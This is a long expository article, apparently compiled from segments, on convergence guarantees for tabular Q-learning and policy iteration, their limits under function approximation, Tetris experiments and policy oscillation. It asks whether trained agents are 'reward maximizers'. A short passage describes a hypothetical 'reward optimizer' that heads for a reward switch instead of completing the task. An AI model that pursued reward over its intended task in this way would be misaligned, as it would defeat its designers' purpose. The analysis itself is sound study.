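# Convergence guarantees in tabular reinforcement learning and the practice of deep reinforcement learning

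## The guarantee, the trained agent and three meanings of "reward maximizer"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After acting, the program receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models. Its mathematics goes back to the 1950s. Its best-known results include convergence theorems, which state that certain algorithms reach the best possible way of acting when a task is small enough to store in a table.

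Most agents that people now care about are neural networks, which the theorems do not cover. People still describe trained agents as reward maximizers. Whether the theorems justify this description depends partly on the conditions under which they hold and partly on what "reward maximizer" means, because people use the term in at least three ways.

### A walk across a grid

A toy task in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The agent, here only the program that picks the moves, starts in the top left corner of a five-by-five grid and can go up, down, left or right. A move off the edge leaves it where it was. The agent loses one point for every move except the one that reaches the goal in the bottom right corner, which earns ten points and ends the walk.

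This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the field's standard model of a task. An MDP has states (the 25 cells), actions (the four moves), transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead to each state), and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached its cell. In the grid, each move has only one possible outcome, but the definition also allows random outcomes.

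The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones weighted down by a discount factor gamma below 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Bista sets the discount factor, gamma, to 0.99. The shortest walk to the goal takes eight moves, seven with a reward of −1 and a last one with +10, and its return is about 2.53. A detour of two moves lowers the return to 0.49. With gamma at 0.9, even the shortest walk has a return of −0.43, because the +10 comes seven steps after the first −1 and is discounted by more than half.

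A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An action value, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking an action in a state and following a given policy afterwards. In the cell just left of the goal, moving right has the value 10 under any policy, because the walk ends at the goal. One cell further left, moving right has the value −1 + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9 if the policy then moves right again, and a lower value if it moves left.

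### What one update changes

A learning program has to estimate these values. Tabular methods store a separate number for every pair of state and action, which makes a hundred numbers for the grid. Suppose that all of them begin at zero and that the program corrects an entry by moving it halfway towards a target. On the first walk along the bottom row, the last move earns a reward of 10, and its entry rises to 5. On the second walk, when the program updates the entry for the move before that one, the target is the reward for the move plus the discounted estimate for the next cell, −1 + 0.99 × 5 = 3.95. Updating one estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. The target is still well below the true value of 8.9, but it improves as the estimate for the next cell improves, and the program can learn from each step without waiting for the walk to end.

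Each such update changes one entry out of a hundred and leaves the other 99 alone, right or wrong.

A neural network computes all its estimates from shared parameters, called weights. This is a form of function approximation. In a much simplified case, there is a single weight w, and the estimate for moving down is w times the column number. When w is 1, the estimates for the five columns are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An update that raises the estimate in column five from 5 to 6 has to raise w to 1.2, which also raises the estimate in column three from 3 to 3.6, although the program has learned nothing about column three. A real network has many more weights and can adjust its estimates more flexibly, but an update at one state still changes the estimates at others.

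Sharing weights also interferes with bootstrapping. In the table, raising the estimate for a move doesn't change its target (unless the move leads back to the same cell). With shared weights, the same correction can also shift the estimate for the next state, and therefore the target.

A good reason to accept the trouble of using a network is that a table quickly becomes too large to fill. Bista calculates the table size for a robot whose state has six quantities, such as position, velocity and battery level. If each quantity takes only 20 possible values and the robot has five actions, the table needs 320 million entries. With ten quantities it needs about 51 trillion. A robot would never visit most of those states, and a table holds no useful estimate for a state the program has not visited. A network carries over what it learned in similar states.

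To learn what moves are worth, a program has to try some that look inferior. It might move at random one time in ten while it estimates the values of a policy that never does so. Learning about one policy from data with a different distribution from the one that policy would produce is called off-policy learning. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training begins, such as the halfway step, the share of random moves and, for a network, its width. The random seed is the number that determines the random choices of a run, such as a network's initial weights and the random moves. Two runs that differ only in the seed see different data and can end with different policies.

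### Three things that people call a reward maximizer

In the weakest sense, a reward maximizer is a *high-return policy*, one that earns much reward in the situations it was trained on. In a stricter sense, it is an *optimal policy*, which earns the highest possible return from every state of the MDP. In a third sense, used in AI safety research, it is a *reward optimizer*, an agent that reliably chooses reward over the task when the two conflict.

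An agent can fit the weakest sense and neither of the others. For example, a trained agent for the grid might move along the top row and down the right-hand column, earning the full 2.53 from the starting corner, but move left in all sixteen cells off that route. If it is placed just to the left of the goal, one move from ten points, it moves left until it reaches the edge and then pushes against the edge forever, for a return of −100. Its policy counts as high-return because all its training walks began in the top left corner, but it is far from optimal.

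Such agents are common, at least by count. There are 70 shortest routes from the starting corner to the goal, and each leaves sixteen cells whose arrows can point anywhere, so about 300 billion ways of filling the grid with arrows earn the full return from the start. Only 65,536 of them, or one in roughly 4.6 million, are optimal from every cell. Training does not pick policies at random, and a program that explores widely will correct many of the bad arrows, so this ratio is not the probability that a trained agent is optimal. But a perfect score from one starting point is very little evidence of how well the agent acts elsewhere.

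Now suppose somebody installs a switch in the bottom left cell that gives the agent twenty points and ends the walk without bringing it any nearer to the goal. Completing the task no longer earns the most reward. The agent with the arrows still follows the top row and the right-hand column to the goal and collects its ten points. It is not a reward optimizer, because a reward optimizer would go to the switch and would reliably make the same kind of choice in similar situations. The definition concerns choices, so it can apply to an agent that contains no explicit representation of reward.

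The stricter two senses are connected, which is why the convergence theorems bear on what agents aim at. If the switch is part of the MDP from the beginning, an optimal policy heads for it from every cell, even those next to the goal, because twenty points a few moves away are worth more than ten immediately. An algorithm guaranteed to reach an optimal policy would therefore produce an agent that prefers the switch. If the MDP contains no switch, optimality does not determine what the agent does when one appears. The connection does not hold in reverse, since an agent might head for every switch it encounters but move so clumsily that it earns almost nothing.

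### The agent's job and the agent's aim

Textbooks describe the agent's task as maximizing reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes the best-known one, in which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write that the agent's "goal is to maximize a numerical reward signal". In the same passage, they caution that "Trying to maximize a quantity does not mean that that quantity is ever maximized." They maintain that the agent is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". Bista poses the problem as "How should the agent change its behavior to obtain higher return?"

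None of this is controversial as a statement of a problem. A teacher may tell a class that their job in the exam is to get the highest mark. That establishes how the exam will be scored, but not what any of the pupils cares about.

The phrase "always trying" is harder to apply to a trained system. During training, the learning algorithm is a plausible candidate for what does the trying, since it takes in rewards and adjusts entries or weights to raise the return. The arrows it produces take in no rewards, so an engineer can switch off both the learning and the reward, and the agent will walk to the goal as it did before. Some trained networks may well contain something that deserves to be called an aim, and its object may even be reward, but establishing that would require examining the network or its behaviour, not just the wording of the problem.

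Abel and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. This gap helps to explain why the two readings are confused. They say that researchers treat the agent as little more than a means of delivering a solution. A popular learning algorithm cannot serve as the missing model, they argue, because any one algorithm is a single instance of the logic that an agent could follow. Their position paper aims to redirect research and does not try to settle what trained agents pursue. Still, if they are right, a theorem about algorithms and MDPs has no term for an agent's aim, so a conclusion about aims needs other support.

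The reward hypothesis is a separate claim that is easily confused with this one. Abel and colleagues state it briefly as "All goals can be well thought of in terms of reward maximization." They report an analysis by Bowling and others of when this is true. If a goal is a set of preferences over outcomes, a reward function can capture it only if the preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory and a fifth condition about time. One of the axioms, completeness, requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes, and Abel and colleagues doubt that people can always supply one, for instance between a walk on the beach and a breakfast. This limits the hypothesis, but even where it holds, it concerns only what a designer can write down as a reward. A designer might express a goal perfectly and still train a network that ends up with some other goal, or with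 none.

### The inference in four steps

Written out, the argument from the theorems to the agent's aim runs as follows.

1. The algorithm provably converges to an optimal policy.
2. An algorithm of this kind trained this agent.
3. So the agent's policy is close to optimal.
4. So the agent aims at reward.

The first problem in getting from 1 to 3 is the phrase "of this kind". The convergence proof covers Q-learning with a table but not Q-learning with a neural network, although the two have nearly the same formula. Bista lists the assumption that tabular convergence transfers to neural networks as a common pitfall. According to Bista, learning can become unstable when function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning are combined, which the field calls the deadly triad. Even with a table, convergence is guaranteed only in the limit of endless training, and every actual run is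 finite.

If the inference breaks here, the theorem is no longer a reason to think the agent is good at its task, though the agent may still be good at it. An engineer can run the agent and measure its return, and many agents that the theorems don't cover get very high returns. These measurements establish only that the policy gets a high return in the situations measured, which is a weaker claim than step 3.

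Getting from 3 to 4 requires a different argument, because an agent with an optimal policy for the grid without the switch could still ignore the switch later. Here too, the conclusion could be true even though the step fails, because an agent might aim at reward for reasons unrelated to convergence.

The two halves of the argument need different evidence. The cases about learning, which test the step from 1 to 3, are finite tables, the game of Tetris, a problem with only two states, Atari games, methods that adjust a policy directly, and simulated robots. The video game CoinRun, the dispute over whether trained agents optimize reward, and the training of language models bear on the step from 3 to 4.

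## Q-learning and policy iteration on a finite table

The convergence proofs concern tasks with a finite table, so these are the tasks where the theorems are most likely to lead to an optimal policy. Policy iteration computes an optimal policy from a full description of the task, while Q-learning has to find one by trial and error. A task with two states is enough to show how both methods depend on the same equation.

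In state A, the agent can "stay", which gives a reward of 1 and leaves it in A, or "go", which gives a reward of 0 and takes it to B. In B it has a single action, which gives a reward of 2 and leaves it in B. The programmer stops each run after a number of steps and restarts the agent in A, but this interruption is not part of the task, so returns are calculated as if the run never ended. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 at every step gives a return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Going therefore has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, while staying in A forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

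### One equation with one solution

The action values of an optimal policy, usually written Q*, satisfy an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman published in 1957:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, b)

Here R(s, a) is the average reward for action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next. The sum runs over all states s′, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in whatever state follows. For "stay" this gives 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. This is higher than 10 because Q* assumes the best behaviour from the next step on, so the agent stays once and then goes.

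The equation defines Q* in terms of itself, so it isn't obvious that any table of numbers satisfies it, or that only one does. The right-hand side defines an operation that turns one table of guesses into another, and a solution is a table that this operation leaves unchanged.

If corresponding entries of two tables differ by at most d, applying the operation to both tables gives results that differ by at most γd. The rewards are the same in both results, so they cancel. In any next state, the largest entries of the two tables differ by at most d, because the action that is best in one table has an entry at most d lower in the other. Averaging over next states keeps the difference within d, and multiplying by γ gives the bound of γd.

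Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. It cannot have two solutions, because it would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem, the starting point of Chen and Maguluri's (2026) survey *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, guarantees that a solution exists. It also guarantees that applying the operation repeatedly to any starting table approaches the solution. This procedure is called value iteration, and it runs as follows on the two-state task.

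| Sweep | "Stay" in A | "Go" in A | The action in B | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 14.58 |
| Limit | 17.2 | 18 | 20 | 0 |

The largest error falls by exactly 10% in each sweep. The value of "go" first exceeds that of "stay" in the third sweep, when every entry is still more than 14 too low. A table can therefore yield an optimal policy long before its values are accurate. Halving the error takes seven sweeps when γ is 0.9 and 69 when it is 0.99.

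### Policy iteration

Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, works directly on the policy, alternating between evaluation and improvement. The evaluation step computes the exact value of every state under the current policy by solving linear equations. The improvement step then checks, in each state, whether the agent would do better by taking a different action once and following the old policy afterwards. If so, the best such action replaces the current one in the policy. The procedure stops when no state has a better action.

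Suppose the first policy for the two-state task is to stay. Evaluation gives 10 for A and 20 for B. In A, staying once more is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and going is worth 18, so the policy switches to "go" after a single evaluation. The second evaluation gives 18 for A. Staying once before going would be worth only 17.2, so policy iteration stops.

The proof that policy iteration always ends at an optimal policy has two parts. The first part compares the old policy π with the new policy π′. By construction, following π′ for one step and π forever after is worth at least as much, from every state, as following π throughout. Following π′ for two steps before returning to π is worth at least as much as following it for one, because the second step of π′ is also at least as good as π's in whatever state the agent has reached. The same argument extends to any number of steps, and discounting makes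 rewards in the distant future negligible. So π′ is at least as good as π in every state, and strictly better in every state where the two policies differ.

A finite task has finitely many policies that assign one action to each state. Policy iteration must eventually stop because each change strictly improves the policy, so it never repeats an earlier one. When it stops, the value of every state equals the value of the best action there, so the values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. That equation has only one solution, so the final policy is optimal.

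Counting the possible policies gives a very weak limit on the number of rounds. The five-by-five grid has 24 cells in which the agent chooses among four moves, which makes about 281 trillion policies. The contraction gives a much better limit. One round of policy iteration improves the values at least as much as one application of the Bellman operation, so it reduces the largest shortfall from the optimum to at most γ times its previous size. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring the shortfall below a hundredth of its initial size, regardless of the number of policies.

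It also follows that if no change of action in a single state improves a policy, the policy is optimal. A table therefore has no bad local optima of this kind, unlike most optimization problems. But applying this argument requires the transition probabilities, the rewards and exact values. With approximate values, as in the Tetris programs, a new policy may be worse than the old one.

### The Q-learning update and its theorem

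Q-learning does without the description of the task. Christopher Watkins proposed it in his thesis of 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the full proof that it converges. When action a in state s has brought reward r and led to state s′, the program changes one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

α is the step size, which was one half in the walk along the bottom row of the grid. The target in square brackets is a single random sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with the observed reward and next state in place of the averages. Q-learning is an off-policy method because the maximum uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent is about to take a different one.

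Watkins and Dayan proved that, with probability 1, every entry in the Q-learning table converges to its value in Q*. They assumed a lookup table for finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and infinitely many updates of every state-action pair. For each pair, the step sizes must sum to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum.

A table stores each value in a separate entry, so the program can correct one without spoiling what it has learned elsewhere. Watkins and Dayan explicitly limited their convergence result to tables in 1992, two decades before Q-learning with large neural networks. They cited Watkins's own finding that Q-learning "may not converge correctly for other representations". A later case shows that values can grow without limit without this restriction.

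If all rewards lie between −M and M, all returns lie between −M/(1 − γ) and M/(1 − γ), and the estimates are bounded too. A single extreme reward also can't throw a table entry arbitrarily far off.

The convergence guarantee requires infinitely many visits to every entry in the table. An entry that the program never updates keeps its initial value, which may be badly wrong, and the error can spread to other entries through their targets. Where rewards or transitions are random, a finite sample also cannot determine an average exactly. Watkins and Dayan acknowledged that this condition may look strong, but argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one.

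*Step sizes with an infinite sum* let an entry move any distance from a bad starting value. Steps of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on add up to only 1/2, so about 58 per cent of the initial estimate stays in the entry permanently, however often the program visits the pair. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) point out in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* that this condition already includes the previous one. No step is larger than 1, so an infinite sum takes infinitely many visits.

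Requiring the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum makes the noise die out. Suppose an action ends the run and gives a reward of 0 or 2 on the toss of a coin, so that its true value is 1. With a constant step of one half, the estimate is at least 1 after every reward of 2 and at most 1 after every reward of 0, and it never settles. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions, and here they produce the plain average of the rewards. Chen and Maguluri's error bounds show that this problem with constant steps is general. The error from the starting guess shrinks exponentially, but an error proportional to the step size remains. A task without randomness has no noise to remove, so the constant step of one half was harmless on the grid, and a step of 1 would have worked as well.

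The proof represents the history of learning as a card game. Each card records one step: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the step size. To play an action in a state, the player searches down from the top of the deck for cards with that state and action, and at each match tosses a coin whose probability of heads is the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward, moves to the next state on the card, and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching, and on reaching the bottom card receives the initial estimate and stops.

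Watkins and Dayan showed first that, after n steps of learning, the Q-table contains exactly the optimal values for the game with n cards. They then used the step-size conditions to show that, as the deck grows, the game's transition probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real task. The game's optimal values therefore approach Q*.

Later proofs usually start from the contraction. The average target for an entry differs from the correct value by at most γ times the largest current error in the table. Once the program has updated every entry often enough for the noise to average out, the largest error has shrunk, and the same argument applies to the smaller error.

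### A greedy program that never finds B

A program can easily fail the visits condition. Suppose all the entries for the two-state task begin at zero, the step size is one half, and the program is purely greedy, so it always takes the action with the highest entry. The two actions in A are tied at first. If the program tries "stay", the reward of 1 raises that entry to 0.5. The entry for "go" is still zero, so the program keeps choosing "stay", whose entry rises to 0.975 and then climbs towards 10.

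The program never goes to B. Its estimate of 10 is correct for an agent that always stays, and no later observation will contradict it. The program therefore settles on a policy worth 10, although one worth 18 was available. This is consistent with the theorem because the program never updates "go".

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) note in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that greedy learning does not, in general, converge to an optimal solution. They add that it had still produced the world's best backgammon program and good systems for controlling elevators. An algorithm that doesn't meet the conditions for guaranteed convergence may therefore still work well. In backgammon, the dice may have provided some of the exploration, since they take even a greedy player into new positions.

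A common remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the program picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise acts greedily. At ε = 0.1, while "stay" leads, the program chooses "go" in one decision out of twenty on average. The first trip to B leaves the entry for "go" at zero, because B's entry is also zero. Twenty steps in B then raise B's entry to about 12.8. On the next trip, the target for "go" is 0.9 × 12.8, or about 11.5, and its entry rises to 5.8. After some more trips "go" overtakes "stay", and their entries approach 18 and 17.2 respectively.

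With a constant ε the values can converge while the behaviour does not, because one decision in twenty in A is still a pointless "stay". Singh and colleagues show that the exploration can fade out. If ε is c divided by the number of visits to the state, with c between 0 and 1, its sum is infinite, so every action still gets infinitely many tries, but the chance of a random action falls to zero. They did not find a way to speed up learning, though. With c at one half, a program makes only about seven random choices in its first million visits to A, and on average fewer than four of these are "go". The condition is easy to satisfy in the limit, but doing so may produce almost no exploration in any run of practical length.

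The best action can depend on whether the agent keeps exploring. Singh and colleagues give a task with three states in which one action is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9 if the agent never explores. If half its actions are exploratory, the values fall to 58.6 and 58.8. The second action is then better because the first leads to a state where a random move loses reward. Q-learning converges to the values for an agent that has stopped exploring. Its convergence theorem therefore describes the greedy policy read off the table, which may differ from how the agent behaves while it learns.

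### A proof that a computer has checked

Convergence proofs are easy to get wrong. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, recalls several published ones with serious gaps, including a peer-reviewed paper whose erratum shows a major result to be wrong. Zhang therefore wrote a convergence proof for Q-learning in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Computer-checked proofs already existed for policy iteration and value iteration, which involve no random sampling, but Zhang's is the first for Q-learning on data from a running Markov chain. One step that a mathematician would call obvious, computing the average of an update given the past, took about a thousand lines, a tenth of the whole proof.

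The theorem checked in Lean is narrower than the 1992 theorem. It requires one fixed policy to choose all the actions during learning. Every state-action pair must be reachable from every other, and the number of steps between visits to a pair must not always be a multiple of some number greater than 1. The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. Zhang attributes this range to the method of proof.

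An epsilon-greedy learner does not meet these conditions, because its policy changes whenever the table does. Zhang expects that case to need major changes to the framework. The two-state task does not meet them either, because nothing in it leads from B back to A. Watkins and Dayan's theorem covers both, because it lets the programmer restart runs and choose actions in any way that keeps visiting every state-action pair. Formalization in Lean has removed nearly all doubt about the core of the mathematics, but engineers still have to check whether a given training run meets the conditions.

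### How long convergence takes

A limit may be so far off that it has no practical meaning. Szepesvari, in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (1997), considered step sizes of one over the number of visits, the textbook choice that satisfies both step-size conditions. He assumed that the program draws its state-action pairs independently from a fixed distribution. If R(1 − γ) is less than one half, the error after t steps then shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

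t to the power −R(1 − γ)

where R is the sampling probability of the rarest pair divided by that of the commonest. In the best case all pairs are equally common and R is 1. At γ = 0.99 the exponent is then −0.01. For this bound to fall by half, t has to grow by a factor of 2 to the power 100, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the rarest pair turns up half as often as the commonest, the factor is 2 to the power 200.

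Szepesvari calls this upper bound "not strict", so it does not prove that any task is this slow, but state B shows that some are. With a step size of one over the visit count, the nth update multiplies the error in B's entry by 1 − (1 − γ)/n. At γ = 0.9, the error takes about 530 updates to fall from 20 to 10 and about 540,000 in total to reach 5. Each further halving takes about a thousand times as many updates as the last. At γ = 0.99, the same calculation gives the full factor of 2 to the power 100.

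The cause is bootstrapping combined with averaging, not noise, since nothing in B is random. The early targets were far too low because they contained the early estimates, and a step size of one over the visit count gives them the same weight as each later target. With a constant step size of one half, the error in B's entry at γ = 0.9 halves every 14 updates.

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that the exponential dependence on 1/(1 − γ) is unavoidable with steps of 1/t. With slightly larger steps of 1/t^ω, where ω is between one half and 1, the time needed grows only as a power of 1/(1 − γ). For ω = 0.8 it is the fifth power, according to the comparison of bounds in Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* At γ = 0.99, that means a factor of 10¹⁰ instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Both step sizes satisfy the conditions of the 1992 convergence theorem,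 so an engineer cannot use that theorem to choose between them.

Li and colleagues then settled how good Q-learning can be with well-chosen steps. They assumed rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that supplies one sample for every state-action pair in each round. To bring all entries within ε of Q*, for ε up to 1, Q-learning needs a number of samples of the order of

(states × actions) / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

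leaving out constants and logarithms. They also constructed a task with four states and two actions on which Q-learning cannot do better in its dependence on γ and ε, at least with the usual kinds of step size. A program that first estimates the transition probabilities and then plans with them needs fewer samples, by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

A grid of 100 cells with four moves has 400 state-action pairs. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the formula gives 400 × 10⁸, or 40 billion, samples. Returns in such a task can be as high as 100, so the resulting values are accurate to one per cent of the range.

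If every entry in the Q-table is within ε of its true value, the greedy action can be worse than the best action by up to 2ε. The agent may lose that much at every step, for a total loss of up to 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this bound is 200, which is more than the largest possible return, so that level of accuracy guarantees nothing about the policy. To guarantee a policy within 1 of the optimum, ε has to be 0.005, which raises the number of samples given by the formula to 1.6 × 10¹⁵.

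These worst-case figures have to cover every task of a given size, so they are poor predictions for any particular one, and a real grid may be far easier. If the moves have no randomness, a step size of 1 turns each round of Q-learning into a sweep of value iteration. Then 459 sweeps, or fewer than 184,000 samples, bring every entry within 1 of its true value. In the two-state task, the true values of the two entries for A differ by 0.8, so the greedy policy is right once both entries are within 0.4 of their true values.

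Atari games have too many possible states for a table. A screen has 210 by 160 pixels in up to 128 colours, which allows about 10⁷⁰⁸⁰⁰ different pictures, though nearly all of them look like static and never occur in a game. A fairer count might start from the console's 128 bytes of built-in memory, which can be in about 10³⁰⁸ different states. That is still too many for any table, and no program could visit each state once, let alone infinitely often. An agent for such a game therefore needs function approximation in place of the table on which Watkins and Dayan's proof depends.

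### An optimal table and the agent's aim

If the task is small and training runs long enough, the greedy policy is optimal in every state of the MDP, including states the agent rarely visits. For a finite table, the theorem therefore justifies calling the agent a "reward maximizer" in the second sense.

None of this requires the agent to represent reward. The entries of a Q-table equal expected returns, so they can reasonably be called a representation of future reward. But an engineer can delete them and keep only the best action for each state, and the agent will still be optimal in every state. Policy iteration outputs only these actions anyway.

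Even while learning continues, an optimal table may barely adjust when the reward changes. Suppose the program uses a step size of one over the visit count, and the programmer cuts the reward in B to zero after a million visits. The first update without reward then lowers B's entry by two millionths. Singh and colleagues note that exploration that fades out similarly makes the program slower to adapt. A program with a constant step size and constant exploration would follow the reward much more closely. It comes closest to pursuing reward, but with random rewards it violates the theorem's step-size conditions.

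Watkins and Dayan proved that the action values in tabular Q-learning converge. They also proved that an agent that always picks the action with the highest converged value acts optimally in the task where it learned those values, but they made no claim about what such an agent wants.

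## Tetris: policy iteration with approximate values

The proof for policy iteration requires the exact value of every state under the current policy. Bertsekas and Ioffe (1996), in *Temporal Differences-Based Policy Iteration and Applications in Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, ran a version of the method on Tetris with approximate values, and the policy no longer improved steadily from round to round.

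In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time onto a board ten squares wide and twenty high. The pieces come in seven shapes, and the player chooses a rotation and a column for each one. Full rows vanish, and the game ends when the stacked squares reach the top. The state is the board together with the falling piece, and the reward is the number of rows removed.

Tetris meets most of the conditions for exact policy iteration. It has finitely many states, and the programmer knows the rules and the probability of each piece. The rewards are not discounted, but every game eventually ends, however well the player plays, and Bertsekas and Ioffe note that the theory carries over to such tasks. But the table would be too large. Each of the 200 squares can be full or empty, and there are seven possible pieces, so there are 7 × 2²⁰⁰ states, or more than 10⁶¹.

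### Twenty-two weights

Bertsekas and Ioffe replaced the table with a constant plus a weighted sum of 21 features of the board: the heights of the ten columns, the nine height differences between neighbouring columns, the height of the tallest column and the number of holes. Counting the constant, there are 22 weights. Two boards with the same column heights and the same number of holes get the same value, even if the holes in one are much harder to clear, so no choice of weights can get every value right.

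To place a piece, the program tries every possible placement, adds the number of rows cleared to the estimated value of the resulting board, and takes the placement with the highest total. In each round of training, it plays about 100 games this way and then fits new weights to a set of targets, which depend on a parameter λ. At λ = 1, the target for a board is the number of rows the program went on to clear in that game. At λ = 0, it is the reward for the next move plus the old estimate for the next board, which is bootstrapping. Intermediate values of λ blend the two targets.

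The program scored in the low tens with its starting weights. Within a few rounds it scored in the thousands, and its best policy averaged 3,183 rows at λ = 0.6. Only λ = 1 made no satisfactory progress, which Bertsekas and Ioffe attributed to the large random variation in game scores. As training continued, scores fell substantially with every method that had worked at all. "We have no explanation for this intriguing phenomenon," they wrote, and they could find nothing distinctive about the weights of the best policies.

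They also tried TD(λ), which adjusts the weights in small steps. It provably converges when the policy is held fixed, whereas they had no such proof for their own way of fitting the weights. But TD(λ) barely learned to play, so they abandoned it.

A programming error may have caused part of the decline in scores. Scherrer repeated the study in *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007). According to *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris* (Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer, 2013), this rerun corrected a bug and reached about 4,000 rows with steadier learning curves. The bug can't be the whole explanation, though, because Paul Wagner later also saw scores rise and fall with these features.

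### What an evaluation error can cost

Each round of exact policy iteration reduces the largest shortfall from the optimum to at most γ times its previous size. Suppose instead that the estimated value of any state can be wrong by up to e. The greedy action can then be worse than the best one by up to 2γe. The factor of 2 arises as it does with an inaccurate Q-table, and the factor of γ arises because the error is in the value of the next state. These losses can total up to 2γe/(1 − γ).

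Each round therefore shrinks the old loss by a factor of γ but can add 2γe/(1 − γ). The two effects balance when the loss reaches the standard bound, which Scherrer credits to a 1996 textbook by Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis:

eventual loss ≤ 2γe/(1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99 the factor multiplying e is 19,800, so an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 198 on the loss. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is uninformative unless e is below about 0.005. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires an error of about 0.00005.

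A program would lose as much as the formula allows only if its errors did the greatest possible harm in round after round, and many real errors don't change which action ranks highest. With an error of 0.01, the policy may be excellent or useless, and we can't tell which from the theorem. The theorem does show that the loss goes to zero as the error does, so there is nothing wrong in principle with approximate evaluation. But e is the largest error over all 10⁶¹ states, which are too many to check.

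If the policy stops changing, switching the action in any single state gains at most 2γe, and the total loss is at most 2γe/(1 − γ). For the same error of 0.01, the bound on the total loss is 1.98 instead of 198.

The formula can't be used for Tetris, because γ is 1 and the denominator is zero. Scherrer derived a replacement that relies on every game ending. Its factor is roughly the square of a number at least as large as the average length of the best player's games. Gabillon and colleagues' best controller places around 130 million pieces per game, so the factor is above 10¹⁶.

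### Two policies that recommend each other

Exact policy iteration never returns to an earlier policy, but with approximate values it can cycle through the same policies, which researchers call policy oscillation. *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* (Wagner, 2011) gives an example with two junctions. At the first, going left leads to the second junction and going right ends the run with no reward. At the second, either choice ends the run, with a reward of 1 for going right and nothing for going left. A table has separate entries for the two junctions, so policy iteration finds "left, then right".

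Suppose that the program cannot distinguish between the junctions and keeps only one estimate for left and one for right. While it evaluates a policy, it makes the opposite of the policy's move one time in twenty, so that it has some data on both. The average returns are as follows.

| Policy evaluated | Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Next greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.03 | 0.49 | Always right |
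| Always right | 0.90 | 0.05 | Always left |

Under "always left", the program is at the second junction about half the time, and turning right there is rewarded. Once it always turns right, it almost never gets past the first junction, where the rare left turn now leads straight to the reward. So it switches back to "always left", and the cycle repeats forever. Without the exploratory moves, both policies earn nothing. These figures are exact averages for the old policy, but a new policy changes both which junction the program is likely to be at and what happens next.

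The same thing can happen with the weights of a formula. Each setting of the weights has one greedy policy, so the possible settings divide into regions, one for each policy. The program oscillates between two policies when the weights fitted to each one fall in the other's region. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that the policies in such a cycle are not guaranteed to be any good, and there is often no way to find out how they compare with the optimum.

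Wagner explains the cycle by comparison with policy gradient methods, which change a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return. If the program goes left with probability p at each junction, it earns the reward with probability p(1 − p). This is highest at p = ½, where the expected return is ¼, and small gradient steps approach that point from either side. Wagner proves that a greedy step is the limit of a certain kind of gradient step as its length goes to infinity. From any p below ½, a greedy step goes in the right direction but overshoots to p = 1, and the next one goes back to 0. With an exact table, there is always a deterministic optimal policy, so there is no such halfway point to overshoot, and the enormous steps are an advantage because they are fast.

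One remedy is to soften the greedy step, so that the program favors actions with higher estimates without always choosing the highest. Wagner (2013), in *Optimistic Policy Iteration and Natural Actor-Critic*, shows that a substantial class of these softened methods can avoid oscillation but can never converge to an optimal policy, apart from one pathological case.

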